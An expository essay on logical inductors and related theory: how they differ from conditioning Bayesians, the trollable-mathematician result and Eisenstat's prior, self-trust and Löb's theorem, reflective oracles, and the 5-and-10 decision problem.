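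Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning each day's prices on ψ gives another logical inductor, with ψ added to the axioms. As long as ψ is consistent with the original axioms, all the earlier guarantees carry over. The theorem also allows the list of conditions to grow. For example, if an inductor starts with only the rules of logic and is conditioned on one more axiom of Peano arithmetic each day, the result is a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic.

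But the conditioned inductor keeps trading every day, and the theorem concerns the whole sequence P₁(φ | ψ), P₂(φ | ψ), and so on. It does not guarantee that the conditional price on day 50 will match the price of φ on day 9,000, when the deductive process proves ψ, because thousands of days of trading lie in between. If an agent froze its prices on day 50 and only conditioned them from then on, it would be a Bayesian with a fixed prior, and the guarantees would no longer apply.

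### Expecting no net change

If an inductor does not update its beliefs by conditioning, its present and future prices must be connected in some other way. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductor expects its future prices to equal its present ones on average.

To state this, they need the expected value of a quantity that is fixed but hard to compute, such as next month's price of φ. For a quantity X between 0 and 1, the expectation on day n is

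Eₙ(X) = (1/n) · [Pₙ(X > 0) + Pₙ(X > 1/n) + … + Pₙ(X > (n−1)/n)].

With n = 4 and prices of 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 for the four sentences, the expectation is 2.4/4 = 0.6. Now let f(n) be some later day, given by a rule that is not too slow to compute. For every efficiently computable sequence of sentences φₙ, the gap between

Pₙ(φₙ) and Eₙ(the price of φₙ on day f(n))

shrinks to zero as n grows. An inductor that gives even chances to a future price of 0.9 and one of 0.3 must therefore price the sentence at about 0.6 today.

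*Radical Probabilism* (Demski, 2020) gives a betting argument for this property. Suppose an agent prices φ at 0.50 but expects a price of 0.60 in a month. A bookmaker buys a share of φ from the agent for 0.50 and sells the agent, for 0.60, a contract that pays whatever φ costs in a month. A month later, she sells the share back at the current price and uses the money to pay the contract, so she keeps 0.10 whatever that price is.

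A Bayesian's present belief is the average of the beliefs she might hold tomorrow, because she updates by conditioning. If e is the evidence she may see, then P(A) = P(A | e)·P(e) + P(A | not e)·P(not e). An inductor's present price is also the average of its possible future prices, but only approximately and in the long run, and the average does not come from conditional probabilities. This weaker kind of coherence over time rules out predictable drift, such as a price of 0.30 on a sentence that the inductor expects to price at 0.60 next month. It allows a jump from 0.30 to 0.90, whatever the cause, as long as the chance of a fall balanced the chance of the jump beforehand.

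Garrabrant and colleagues strengthen it somewhat by selecting cases according to their future price. Suppose an inductor values many bundles of goods, and we look only at those it will value above 0.70 next month. Given that it will value them this highly, the worth it now expects them to have roughly equals the value it now expects to assign them next month. So it does not expect its high valuations to be overestimates.

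### Leading a Bayesian up and down with true theorems

If an agent has a fixed prior and conditions it on each theorem as the proof comes in, someone who chooses the order of the proofs can manipulate its beliefs. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that this person, whom Demski calls a troll, can keep pushing the agent's probability for a sentence as low as he likes and then as high as he likes forever, without saying anything false. The prior could respect "and", "or" and "not", but it could not be coherent with all of Peano arithmetic. This design is still attractive because it is simpler than an inductor and the agent responds to each new proof exactly as its earlier self would have wanted.

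The simplest version of the proof is mostly due to Scott Garrabrant. It assumes that the agent's prior P is computable and assigns every theorem a positive probability. Let x be any sentence with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. The troll first needs a theorem t such that P(t | x) ≤ ½.

Some theorem must have a probability of at most ½ given x. If every theorem had a probability above ½, every refutable sentence would have a probability below ½, because its negation is a theorem. A program could then tell theorems from refutable sentences by computing their probabilities given x and comparing them with ½. For Peano arithmetic, no program that always gives an answer can do this.

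The troll now shows the agent a proof of "x implies t". This is a theorem, since t is one. Suppose x has probability 0.5, and t has probability 0.4 whether or not x is true. The agent's prior is then:

| | t | not t |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| not x | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Learning "x implies t" removes only the case where x is true and t is false. The remaining cases have a total probability of 0.7, so the probability of x falls to 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. In general, the odds of x against not x fall by at least half, because x keeps at most half its probability and not x keeps all of it.

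If the troll also proved t, he would rule out the case where both are false, and the probability of x would return to 0.5. So he withholds that proof and looks for another theorem to use in the same way. One exists because the agent's new beliefs still meet every assumption of the proof. Ten rounds divide the odds of x by at least 1,024, which lowers its probability from 0.5 to below 0.001. To raise it again, the troll does the same with "not x". If the axioms neither prove nor refute x, he can continue forever. If x is a theorem, he can continue until he proves it.

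Demski gives the Banach–Tarski theorem as a real example of the mechanism. The axiom of choice implies that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Someone who learns this may reasonably become less confident in the axiom, because it has a consequence that seemed unlikely. The troll simply selects for such consequences.

Demski is less worried about actual trolls, which few mathematicians face, than about mathematicians trolling themselves, because an unlucky order of investigation can have the same effect as a malicious one. A colleague suggested that the agent should consider how the proofs were selected, just as a person who sees coloured balls from a pit should ask whether someone picked them at random. Demski agreed in principle but had not found a good way to model this.

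No troll can keep a logical inductor's probabilities swinging forever by choosing the order of proofs, because a trader who buys below 0.40 and sells above 0.60 would profit from the swings. This holds for every computable order of proofs. The inductor avoids the problem by not conditioning, which Demski considers a drawback because an agent that responds to proofs in another way may want to rewrite itself to respond as its current beliefs recommend.

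### Eisenstat's prior

*An Untrollable Mathematician* (Demski, 2018) describes Sam Eisenstat's way to update by conditioning without being vulnerable to the troll. (It is separate from Eisenstat's Bayesian Logical Induction, which tries to give an inductor early beliefs that its later self can use.) His prior starts with a fixed distribution μ that gives every sentence a positive probability. One draws sentences from μ endlessly, discarding any that contradict those already kept under the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The prior probability of a sentence is the chance that it appears in the resulting sequence.

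Demski had used a similar procedure in 2012. Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the sequence as the order in which the agent will see proofs. When the agent sees the first proof, of a sentence s, it conditions on "the first sentence drawn is s" instead of on s alone. It conditions on the second draw when it sees the second proof, and so on.

This defeats the troll because the agent no longer treats "x implies t" as evidence against x. The chance of drawing "x implies t" first is the same whatever comes later, so seeing it affects x only by restricting which sentences can follow. x may still be drawn next, so as long as the proofs so far have not settled x, its probability is at least μ(x). By the same reasoning, it is at most 1 − μ(not x). If x and "not x" each have a chance of 0.01 under μ, no sequence of theorems that leaves x unsettled can push its probability below 0.01 or above 0.99.

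The probabilities also converge, even for sentences that the axioms never settle. For a given sentence x, some finite set of sentences is large enough that the agent will almost certainly draw x or "not x" before it draws any undecided sentence outside the set. The proofs can establish only finitely many relations among the sentences in this set. Once they have established all they ever will, and have settled enough of the sentences outside the set, later theorems hardly affect the probability of x. The limit depends on which theorems the agent eventually sees, not on their order.

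So a Bayesian can learn from proofs without their order fully controlling its probabilities. But the bound is weak for most sentences. Since μ sums to 1, it can give at most 100 sentences a chance of 0.01 or more, and the bound allows the probability of any other sentence to swing below 1% before it settles.

A more serious objection is that mathematicians do not think this way and seem right not to. Many computer scientists came to doubt that P = NP, the claim that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, partly because so many ways it might have been true had failed. Under Eisenstat's prior, such failures do not count against a claim in this way, and it is hard to see how they could without making the agent vulnerable to the troll again. The prior also treats theorems as random draws, although the axioms fix in advance what follows from them. After a thousand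 carefully chosen theorems in a row, the agent still expects the next one to be an ordinary draw from μ.

Eisenstat's prior cannot learn patterns either. If a program has produced a thousand sentences and all were theorems, a logical inductor comes to assign the next one a high probability, but this prior does not. Appel (2018), in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, tries to add this ability. Appel's version also draws random programs that accept or reject sequences of sentences. A program is dropped if it runs too long, rejects the theorems seen so far, or rejects both a sentence and its negation. When the remaining programs disagree about a sentence, the prior chooses between it and its negation with odds that depend on the weight of the programs on each side. Conditioning on theorems then favours the programs whose constraints hold in mathematics.

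Appel presents this as unfinished. A sensible constraint can eventually reject both a sentence and its negation, so it becomes likely under the prior that the constraint will one day lapse. Appel also points out that strict consistency for "and", "or" and "not" is already too demanding, since it rules out uncertainty about very large logical puzzles built from these three words.

### Old evidence

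The case of Einstein and Mercury's orbit is a good test of these accounts. A Bayesian who is already certain of the old evidence e cannot become more confident in the theory h by conditioning on e. If "h implies e" means only "h is false or e is true", conditioning on it does not help either, since it also has probability 1. Garber avoids this difficulty by treating "h implies e" as an unanalysed sentence, but this leaves open how much that sentence should support h.

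An inductor could do a little better here. Garrabrant and colleagues note that its sentences can be about observations as well as mathematics. The sentence "there is a derivation of e from h" has its own price, which can be low even when e is certain. If theories that explained old anomalies have usually gone on to predict well, a trader can profit by buying shares in a theory whenever someone finds such a derivation. The record of similar cases determines how much the theory's price rises. This works only if there is a long run of such cases with known outcomes, so it guarantees nothing about a single case such as Einstein's in 1915.

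Garrabrant and colleagues claim only that inductors solve the problem of old evidence in "a weak sense". An inductor gets better at finding patterns in data it already has and at using them in its current prices. In their algorithm, a trader that joins late may use a pattern in old data that nobody had exploited before. But it earns nothing for fitting the old data, because its budget grows only through trades it makes after it joins. A trader using a theory that explains Mercury's orbit would therefore have to make money on questions that are still open. Scientists seem to give a theory more credit than this for explaining what was already known.

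The harder part of Einstein's work was inventing the theory. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that an inductor has little to offer here, because it "invents" theories by running through every efficient method of finding patterns.

### Belief change without conditioning

An inductor doesn't set its prices by conditioning, and Demski argues in *Radical Probabilism* that rational beliefs need not come from conditioning either. The term "radical probabilism" comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who reached a similar view, apparently without an interest in logical uncertainty.

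Conditioning, the orthodox rule for updating beliefs, rests on assumptions that are easy to overlook. It assumes that beliefs change only in response to observations and that the agent becomes certain of whatever it observes. In the standard picture, as Schwarz describes it, the agent is sure to update on the evidence if it is true and sure not to if it is false. Conditioning also assumes rigidity, which means that observing B does not change any probability conditional on B. If the new probability of B is 1 and P(A | B) has not changed, then the new probability of A must equal the old P(A | B), as conditioning requires.

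Jeffrey first dropped certainty. Someone who sees a cloth in dim light may become 80% confident that it is red without being certain of anything that would justify exactly 80%. If rigidity still holds, her new probability for any other claim A is

0.8 · P(A | red) + 0.2 · P(A | not red).

He then also dropped rigidity and the requirement of an observation, so a person may change her mind simply because she has thought for longer.

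A well-known Dutch book argument opposes revising beliefs other than by conditioning. Suppose an agent's conditional price for A given B is 0.60, but after learning B it will price A at 0.40. A bookmaker sells the agent a conditional contract on A for 0.60 and, if B turns out true, buys it back for 0.40. A small side bet against B gives the bookmaker a profit if B is false as well. Demski objects that the bookmaker must know beforehand that the price will fall. If it might equally well rise to 0.80, the bookmaker cannot tell which side to take. The argument shows only that an agent who knows how it will revise its beliefs should plan to do so by conditioning. It does not cover an agent who has yet to work through a long proof and so does not know what it will think of it.

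Demski keeps other constraints, including that an agent should expect no net change in its beliefs. Beliefs must also converge, which conditioning alone does not ensure. Suppose a Bayesian is sure that a coin lands heads either one third or two thirds of the time, and gives each hypothesis probability ½. If the coin is actually fair, the numbers of heads and tails will be equal infinitely often, and each time the next toss will move her probability for each hypothesis from ½ to ⅓ or ⅔, so her beliefs never converge. Including a fair coin among her hypotheses would fix this, but then convergence depends on her having the right hypothesis, or at least a best one, from the start.

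An agent should also be calibrated. If claims it calls 80% likely turn out to be true 90% of the time, it should notice and raise its estimates, even if it has no hypothesis that explains the error. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a version of this for inductors. Among provable or refutable sentences that an inductor assigns a probability near 0.80, the proportion that are true converges to about 0.80, if it converges at all.

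A Bayesian can object that a computer program always revises its beliefs by some fixed rule, so a bookmaker with a faster computer could run the program in advance and beat it. This is true of every computable inductor, but the bookmaker could also compute digits of π in advance and beat the agent on those. The exploitation criterion excludes her in both cases because she uses too much computing power. Demski's argument therefore needs a limit on the bookmaker's computing power, which Jeffrey's original argument did not mention. The argument for convergence also needs a looser idea of a Dutch book, since a bettor who buys low and waits for the price to rise may end up with a worthless share.

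Another reply is that every change of belief can count as conditioning if the evidence need not be a sentence the agent has a probability for. For instance, a Bayesian would move from 50% to 60% on seeing evidence that favours the claim by 3 to 2. Demski accepts this and calls such evidence "virtual". But the rule then forbids only raising a probability from zero, because we work out the strength of the evidence from the change it was supposed to justify.

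The orthodox view has a clearer advantage in planning. A Bayesian's conditional probabilities already specify what she will believe after any observation, so she can decide today what to do in each case. An agent that changes its mind by thinking can't plan this way, because it would have to do the thinking to find out what it will believe.

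## Beliefs about one's own beliefs and choices

A program computes a logical inductor's prices, so each price is itself a mathematical fact, and the inductor can assign probabilities to claims about it. Some of these claims look paradoxical. Using a standard device from Kurt Gödel's work in logic, one can write for each day n a sentence χₙ that is true exactly when

Pₙ(χₙ) < 0.5,

which means that its own price on day n is below 0.5. A low price makes the sentence true and a high price makes it false, so every price seems to be wrong.

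### How the price settles

Suppose traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling. At any price below 0.50, the sentence is true and a share will pay 1, so they all buy. At 0.50 or above, it is false and a share is worthless, so they all sell. No price therefore balances the market. Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that a market needs something like continuity to have accurate beliefs about itself.

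Traders' orders must change continuously with the price, so the market maker can find a price very close to 0.50 at which they roughly cancel. If that price is exactly 0.4999, the sentence is true, and each share bought that day gains 0.5001. But no trader can buy heavily at 0.4999 and sell heavily at 0.5001, because its order would have to jump between those prices.

The *paradox resistance* theorem covers any rational threshold p strictly between 0 and 1. Let χ₁, χ₂, χ₃, … be an efficiently computable sequence of sentences such that, for every n, the axioms prove that χₙ is true if and only if Pₙ(χₙ) < p. Then Pₙ(χₙ) approaches p as n grows.

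To see why, take p = 0.5 and suppose the price on day n fell below 0.45 for infinitely many n. The sentences for those days are all true. As in the argument for provability induction, a trader could buy one share at a time and wait for the sentence to be proved, which happens once the deductive process has worked out that day's price. It would gain at least 0.55 each time. The trader can increase its order gradually as the price falls from 0.47 to 0.45, since the sentence is true throughout that range. If the price rose above 0.55 infinitely often, a trader could profit in the same way by selling.

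If each sentence in a sequence says that its own price will be below 0.8, a logical inductor's prices for those sentences settle near 0.8. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a very precise brain scanner asking how likely you are to give this very claim a probability below 80% at 10 o'clock tomorrow. Becoming sure that the claim is true pushes your probability above 80% and makes the claim false, while becoming sure that it is false does the reverse. Your probability ends up so close to 80% that you can't tell which side the scanner will report. For an inductor, the proportion of true sentences in the sequence comes arbitrarily close to 0.8 again and again, and no efficient method can find a bias in the prices.

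### What an inductor knows about its own prices

The *introspection* theorem describes how well an inductor knows its current prices. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … be an efficiently computable sequence of sentences. Let aₙ and bₙ be probabilities that an efficient program can specify, possibly as continuous functions of the prices up to day n. For any efficiently computable sequence of positive rational margins δₙ that shrinks to zero, there are positive errors εₙ, also shrinking to zero, such that for every n:

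- if Pₙ(φₙ) is strictly between aₙ + δₙ and bₙ − δₙ, the day-n price of "aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ" is above 1 − εₙ;
- if Pₙ(φₙ) is not strictly between aₙ − δₙ and bₙ + δₙ, the day-n price of that sentence is below εₙ.

Suppose the range is 0.60 to 0.80 and the margin on some late day is 0.01. The inductor assigns a probability near 1 to the price of φₙ being in the range if that price is 0.70, and a probability near 0 if it is 0.85. The theorem gives no guarantee for a price of 0.795, because it is within 0.01 of the upper end of the range.

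Without the margins, the theorem would contradict paradox resistance. Suppose the price of χₙ is 0.4999. An exact version of the theorem would require the inductor to be almost certain that "the price of χₙ is below 0.5", but that sentence is equivalent to χₙ, which has a price of about 0.5. With the margins, the theorem doesn't apply because 0.4999 is too close to 0.5. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that the inductor's expected value for its own current price approaches the price itself, so it can estimate the price roughly even though it can't tell which side of 0.5 the price is on.

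The *self-trust* theorem is about later prices. Let f(n) be a later day, as in the theorem about expecting no net change, and let Qₙ be the price that φₙ will have on day f(n). Let pₙ be a rational probability that an efficient program can specify in the same way as aₙ and bₙ, and let δₙ again be efficiently computable positive rationals, which need not shrink this time. Define a weight wₙ that is 0 if Qₙ is at most pₙ, rises steadily as Qₙ increases, and reaches 1 at pₙ + δₙ. Then

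Eₙ(1(φₙ) · wₙ) ≳ pₙ · Eₙ(wₙ),

where 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if not, and "≳" means that the left side can fall short of the right only by an amount that shrinks to zero as n grows. Dividing both sides by Eₙ(wₙ) gives the rough meaning: given that the inductor will later assign φₙ a probability above pₙ, it already assigns φₙ a probability of at least about pₙ. For example, it may price a sentence at 0.30 today and still price it at 0.95 or more on the condition that its later price will exceed 0.95. If it thinks such a rise very unlikely, though, both sides are close to zero and the theorem says little.

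The weight must be gradual because some sentences are about their own later prices. Let φₙ be true exactly when its later price Qₙ is below 0.5. If Qₙ is at least 0.5, φₙ is false, so the inductor learns to price φₙ near 0 conditional on Qₙ ≥ 0.5. A theorem with a sharp cutoff would require this conditional price to be at least 0.5, so it would be false. Suppose instead that the weight rises from 0 at Qₙ = 0.49 to 1 at Qₙ = 0.51. The later price will be very close to 0.5, perhaps 0.4999, which makes φₙ true, or 0.5001, which makes it false. Both cases get a weight of about ½, so the weighted probability of φₙ is about 0.5, above the required 0.49. The inductor can therefore trust its later beliefs in general and still know that a particular one will be wrong.

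### Löb's theorem and the limits of proof

Mathematicians once hoped for a stronger kind of self-trust, in which a system of axioms would prove that its own proofs are reliable. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, shows how little of this is possible. If □P stands for "P is provable", the theorem is

□(□P → P) → □P.

By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. It can therefore prove this conditional only for statements it can prove anyway, although one might expect a sensible system to prove it for every P, since the system presumably proves only truths. For example, if it proved "if 1+1=3 is provable, then 1+1=3", it would also prove that 1+1=3.

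The argument uses another sentence that refers to itself. Assume the system proves "if P is provable, then P". Let S be a sentence that is true exactly when the provability of S implies P. Suppose S has a proof. The system can check this proof and so prove that S is provable. Together with S, this gives it a proof of P, so by the assumption P is true. So if S is provable, then P is true, which is what S states. The system can carry out this argument itself, so it proves S, and therefore P.

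This is a serious problem for an agent that takes an action only after proving it safe. Suppose the agent wants to hand its work to a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. It can't check each of the successor's actions in advance, because a useful successor will meet situations that the agent can't foresee. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare this to planning a driving route before visiting a new city without planning each step. They use the term *Vingean reflection* for trusting a later self to pursue one's goals when one can't predict exactly what it will do.

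The agent therefore needs to prove that any action the successor proves safe is safe. By Löb's theorem, an agent that could prove this could also prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. The agent could instead build a successor with weaker axioms that it can prove sound, as set theory does for the Peano axioms. But that successor would need a still weaker successor of its own, and so on.

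Dropping the requirement for proof creates the opposite problem. Demski and Garrabrant describe agents that trust their later selves without reason and put off a task forever because they can always do it later.

A logical inductor learns from experience that its later prices are reliable, without having to prove it. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns exact implications that a system proves, while the self-trust theorem gives only a probability with a shrinking error. The inductor comes to trust its axioms in a similar way. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the day-n price of "no proof of a contradiction from those axioms has f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches 1. An inductor for Peano arithmetic can learn to trust set theory to the same extent, if set theory is consistent. But its price for the unrestricted claim that the Peano axioms are consistent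 stays below 1 even in the limit.

The self-trust theorem is not enough for an agent with a successor. It holds only in the long run and gives no bound on when the error becomes small, so an agent can't rely on it for a single important decision. It also concerns the later prices of the same inductor, not the beliefs of a successor with a different design. A later self with accurate beliefs might still act on them badly, and the theorem doesn't settle whether the agent would rewrite its decision procedure.

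### From a stable price to an unstable choice

An inductor doesn't make decisions, so an agent that uses one needs a rule for turning prices into actions. The usual rule is to take the action with the highest expected value. Even if the expected values change continuously with the prices, a tiny change in one price can reverse the choice when two actions are almost equally good.

Suppose an agent drives to town every day by the left road or the right road, and a collector charges a toll of 1 on one of them. Let p be the agent's price today for "the agent takes the left road today". The collector reads p and stands on the left road with probability p and on the right road otherwise. The expected toll is p on the left and 1 − p on the right. The agent therefore takes the left road if p is below 0.5 and the right road if not.

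If the axioms describe the agent's program, they prove that the sentence "the agent takes the left road today" is true exactly when the sentence's price is below 0.5. This is the paradoxical sentence again, so its price approaches 0.5. At 0.4999 the agent turns left, and at 0.5001 it turns right. Continuity makes the traders' orders balance, but it doesn't smooth the agent's action, because the action is one of the facts the traders bet on rather than an order.

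Here the abrupt switch is nearly harmless, because the two roads have almost the same expected toll. It does damage if the collector runs the agent's program and stands on whichever road the agent is about to take. "The collector is on the left road" and "the agent takes the left road" are then provably equivalent, so their prices converge. An agent that treats the collector's position as fixed, as causal decision theory recommends, still compares p with 1 − p, and its price is still near 0.5. It expects a toll of about 0.5 on either road but pays 1 every day.

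The inductor is right about this, since its price for "the agent pays a toll today" approaches 1. The agent's mistake is to calculate the toll on each road as if the collector's position did not depend on its choice. If it calculated each toll assuming it takes that road, it would get about 1 for both, which is correct but doesn't help it choose. The offer that Oesterheld and colleagues describe, which pays 1 only to an agent whose program would refuse it, causes the same kind of problem.

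One remedy is to make the choice continuous too. The agent could take the left road with a probability that falls linearly from 1 at p = 0.49 to 0 at p = 0.51, using a coin flip the collector can't predict. At p = 0.5 it turns left half the time, so the price matches the frequency, and if the collector has to guess, the agent pays only half the time. But at p = 0.495 it takes the right road a quarter of the time, even though it expects a toll of 0.505 there and 0.495 on the left. This raises its expected toll by 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0025, so it no longer strictly maximizes expected value.

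### Randomizing only at exact ties

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) shows how an agent can randomize without ever choosing an action that it considers worse. The paper begins with Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. The toll collector and the driver are in effect playing this game. If both players are ordinary deterministic programs that know each other's code, they can't both predict correctly, and if each tries to run the other, neither ever finishes.

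In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it may be unable to compute. A *reflective oracle* answers questions of the form "is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than q?", where M may consult the same oracle. If M always finishes and outputs 0 or 1, the oracle must answer 1 ("yes") when the probability is above q and 0 ("no") when it is below q. When the probability is exactly q, the oracle may answer at random.

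A program can query an oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than ½, then output the opposite of the answer. If the probability were above ½, the oracle would answer 1 and the program would always output 0, a contradiction. If it were below ½, the program would always output 1, also a contradiction. So the probability must be exactly ½, and the oracle must answer 1 half the time. By contrast, an inductor's price for the sentence χₙ only approaches ½, and χₙ is either true or false.

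Fallenstein and colleagues prove that reflective oracles exist by using an extension of Kakutani's fixed point theorem. This is a relative of the theorem behind the market maker's prices, but it allows the answer to jump as long as every mixture of the two answers is allowed at the jump itself. An agent's choice can then be one of the oracle's answers. Suppose actions 0 and 1 have expected utilities u(0) and u(1), both between 0 and 1. The agent considers a program that outputs 1 with probability

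(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2

and asks the oracle whether this is greater than ½. If u(0) = 0.8 and u(1) = 0.6, the probability is 0.4, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes action 0. Only when the two utilities are equal can the oracle randomize.

When several such agents play against each other, they always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. If the driver and the collector both choose this way, each picks the left road with probability ½, and the driver pays half the time. If the driver favoured the left road even slightly, the collector would always stand there, and the driver would then prefer the right. This works because nobody can predict the oracle's random answers. A collector who could see the driver's answer in advance would still catch the driver every day.

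No program can compute a reflective oracle. Some are limit-computable, which means that a program can approach the oracle's answers by revising its guesses but can't determine when it has finished. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), this makes such oracles at least distantly plausible in the real world. The paper acknowledges that the assumption that all players share one oracle is hard to justify. This matters when a game has several equilibria, because different oracles can lead to different equilibria. For example, two drivers who need to agree on which side of the road to use could crash if their oracles differed.

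### Predicting oneself along with the world

The driver with a reflective oracle knows the game it is playing. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study agents that have to learn about their surroundings and themselves together. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole "universe", including what the agent itself will do. The agent predicts its own next action by averaging over these hypotheses, weighted by their current probabilities, and updates the weights after each action as well as after each observation. If h is the history so far, a hypothesis λ that gave the action a probability of λ(a | h) has its weight multiplied by

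λ(a | h) / (the agent's overall probability for a, given h).

The agent's action can therefore be evidence about other agents. Suppose it is about to play a game against a copy of itself, and it considers two universes equally likely. In one, each player cooperates with probability 0.9, and in the other with probability 0.1. If the agent cooperates, the first universe's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the chance that the copy cooperates is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the agent defects, the chance is 0.18. The agent uses these conditional probabilities to compare actions, so it follows a form of evidential decision theory and may cooperate where a causal reasoner would defect.

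If the agent gives positive probability to the true universe, including its own way of choosing, its predictions converge to the truth, both about its own actions and about those of other agents that are predicting it. But this condition, which Meulemans and colleagues call a *grain of truth*, is hard to meet. An ideal agent that considers every computable universe is not itself computable, so none of the universes it considers contains it.

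Reflective oracles can fill this gap, and Meulemans and colleagues also offer an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*, a Solomonoff-style mixture of programs that can all consult an oracle about the mixture's own predictions. They prove that such a mixture exists, with an oracle that may again answer at random only at exact ties. Unlike a reflective oracle, it doesn't arbitrarily assign outputs to programs that never finish. But all agents that use it must share the same prior, and they can consult the oracle only a limited number of times before each action, so they can only approximate the best long-run plan. Neither construction is a practical algorithm, while a logical inductor is at least computable.

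Correct self-prediction doesn't guarantee good choices. Meulemans and colleagues describe an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead and relies on predictions of its own behaviour after that. Even if its prior contains a grain of truth, meaning it gives the truth nonzero probability, in some environments the agent never converges to the policy that is best by its own estimates. Planning further ahead over time, with increasing accuracy, solves this problem.

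To compare its options, even an agent that plans perfectly must give some probability to every possible history, including those in which it takes actions it would never choose. Those probabilities can be badly wrong. An agent that always takes the left road may believe that taking the right road would be strong evidence that it lives in a universe where everything goes badly, so it never takes that road and never finds out that it is mistaken. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for any deterministic policy in any environment, some beliefs of this kind make that policy look best. The agent can then predict its own behaviour perfectly and still be completely wrong about the actions it doesn't take.

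## Conditioning on an action the agent does not take

Even when the choice is between $5 and $10, an agent that chooses with a logical inductor can keep taking the $5, because it never tries the $10 and so never learns that it would do better.

The natural way to choose with an inductor is to condition on each action in turn. Let Aₙ be the action the agent takes on day n, and let Uₙ be the utility it gets, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For each available action a, the agent works out

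Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = a),

which is the inductor's expected value for the utility, calculated from conditional prices instead of ordinary ones. It then takes the action with the highest result. This is evidential decision theory with an inductor's prices as the probabilities. It avoids the mistake of the driver who treated the toll collector's position as fixed.

Soares and Fallenstein (2015) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that if the agent and its surroundings are deterministic, an accurate enough description assigns probability 0 to every action except the one the agent takes. Conditioning on any other action means dividing 0 by 0. Adding some randomness makes the conditional probabilities defined, but it doesn't help much. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to take a poor action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. Given that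 it takes the best action, it has probably been damaged and would pay a lot to be reset, so the best action looks bad. The conditional probability reflects what would cause the agent to take the action as well as what the action would lead to.

An inductor rarely has to divide by zero. Garrabrant and colleagues define a conditional price as 1 when the condition has a price of 0, so an action with a price of exactly 0 would get an estimate of 1 and the agent would take it. The problem arises when an action's price is tiny but positive.

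### Five or ten

In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) has the agent choose every day between taking 5 and taking 10. Its utility is the amount divided by 10, so 0.5 or 1. It takes 5 if Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 5) is greater than Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 10), and 10 otherwise. Garrabrant shows that with some logical inductors the agent takes 5 forever, so we can't prove the result we would hope for, that every such agent ends up taking 10.

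He imagines an inductor in which one trader starts with most of the wealth and spends it on conditional contracts, which are bets that lapse if their condition turns out false. The trader uses them to hold the estimate for taking 5 near 0.5, which is correct, and the estimate for taking 10 near 0, which is badly wrong.

Suppose that "the agent takes 10" has a price of 0.02 today, and that a share that pays the day's utility if the agent takes 10, and nothing otherwise, costs 0.0002. The estimate for taking 10 is the ratio of these prices, 0.01. To keep the estimate at 0.01, the rich trader sells utility shares at 0.0002 and, for each one, buys a hundredth of a share in "the agent takes 10", so its income and spending cancel. If the agent took 10, the trader would pay out 1 and receive 0.01 for each utility share sold, a loss of 0.99. But the agent compares 0.01 with 0.5 and takes 5. Both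 kinds of share are then worthless, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same tomorrow.

Other traders may know that taking 10 yields a utility of 1. They can buy the contract from the rich trader for 0.01 in the hope of collecting 1, but the agent takes 5, so they only get their money back. They can make a small, certain profit by buying the share at 0.0002 and selling the share at 0.02, since the two are provably worth the same, and keeping the difference of 0.0198. But as the agent keeps taking 5, the price of "the agent takes 10" falls towards 0, and all such profits, over all days, add up to a finite sum, so no trader exploits the market.

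The theorem that an inductor's prices come to respect provable relations doesn't help either. It guarantees that the difference between the two prices shrinks to zero, but the agent chooses by their ratio. Prices of 0.000001 and 0.0001 differ by very little, but their ratio is still 0.01.

Garrabrant's construction requires the deductive process to work out each day's action and utility by the next day, so that the trader gets its money back in time. If the process is slower, the same construction works on days chosen far enough apart. His result applies only to some inductors. The exploitation criterion allows this failure but does not require it, so an agent that relies on the criterion alone is not guaranteed to take the 10.

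### Proofs that make themselves true

The 5-and-10 problem is older than logical induction, and agents that reason by proof can fail it too. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows its own program and the program of its environment, which pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent takes 5 it gets x, and if it takes 10 it gets y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of one in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. Surprisingly, if it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the 5.

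The agent takes the 5 instead of the 10 because it can prove the statement "if the agent takes 5 it gets 5, and if it takes 10 it gets 0". Suppose this statement has a proof. The agent will find the proof and take the 5, which makes the first half true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take 10, and in logic "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false. So if the statement is provable, it is true. The axioms are strong enough to prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem they also prove the statement itself.

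Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. They use the more general term *spurious counterfactual* for a mistaken estimate that an action is bad, which leads the agent to avoid the action and so never get the feedback that would correct the estimate. They admit that their agent is a little rigged, because it takes the 5 when it finds a proof and the 10 by default. An agent that acts on whichever comparison it proves first may do better or worse depending on the order in which it searches for proofs.

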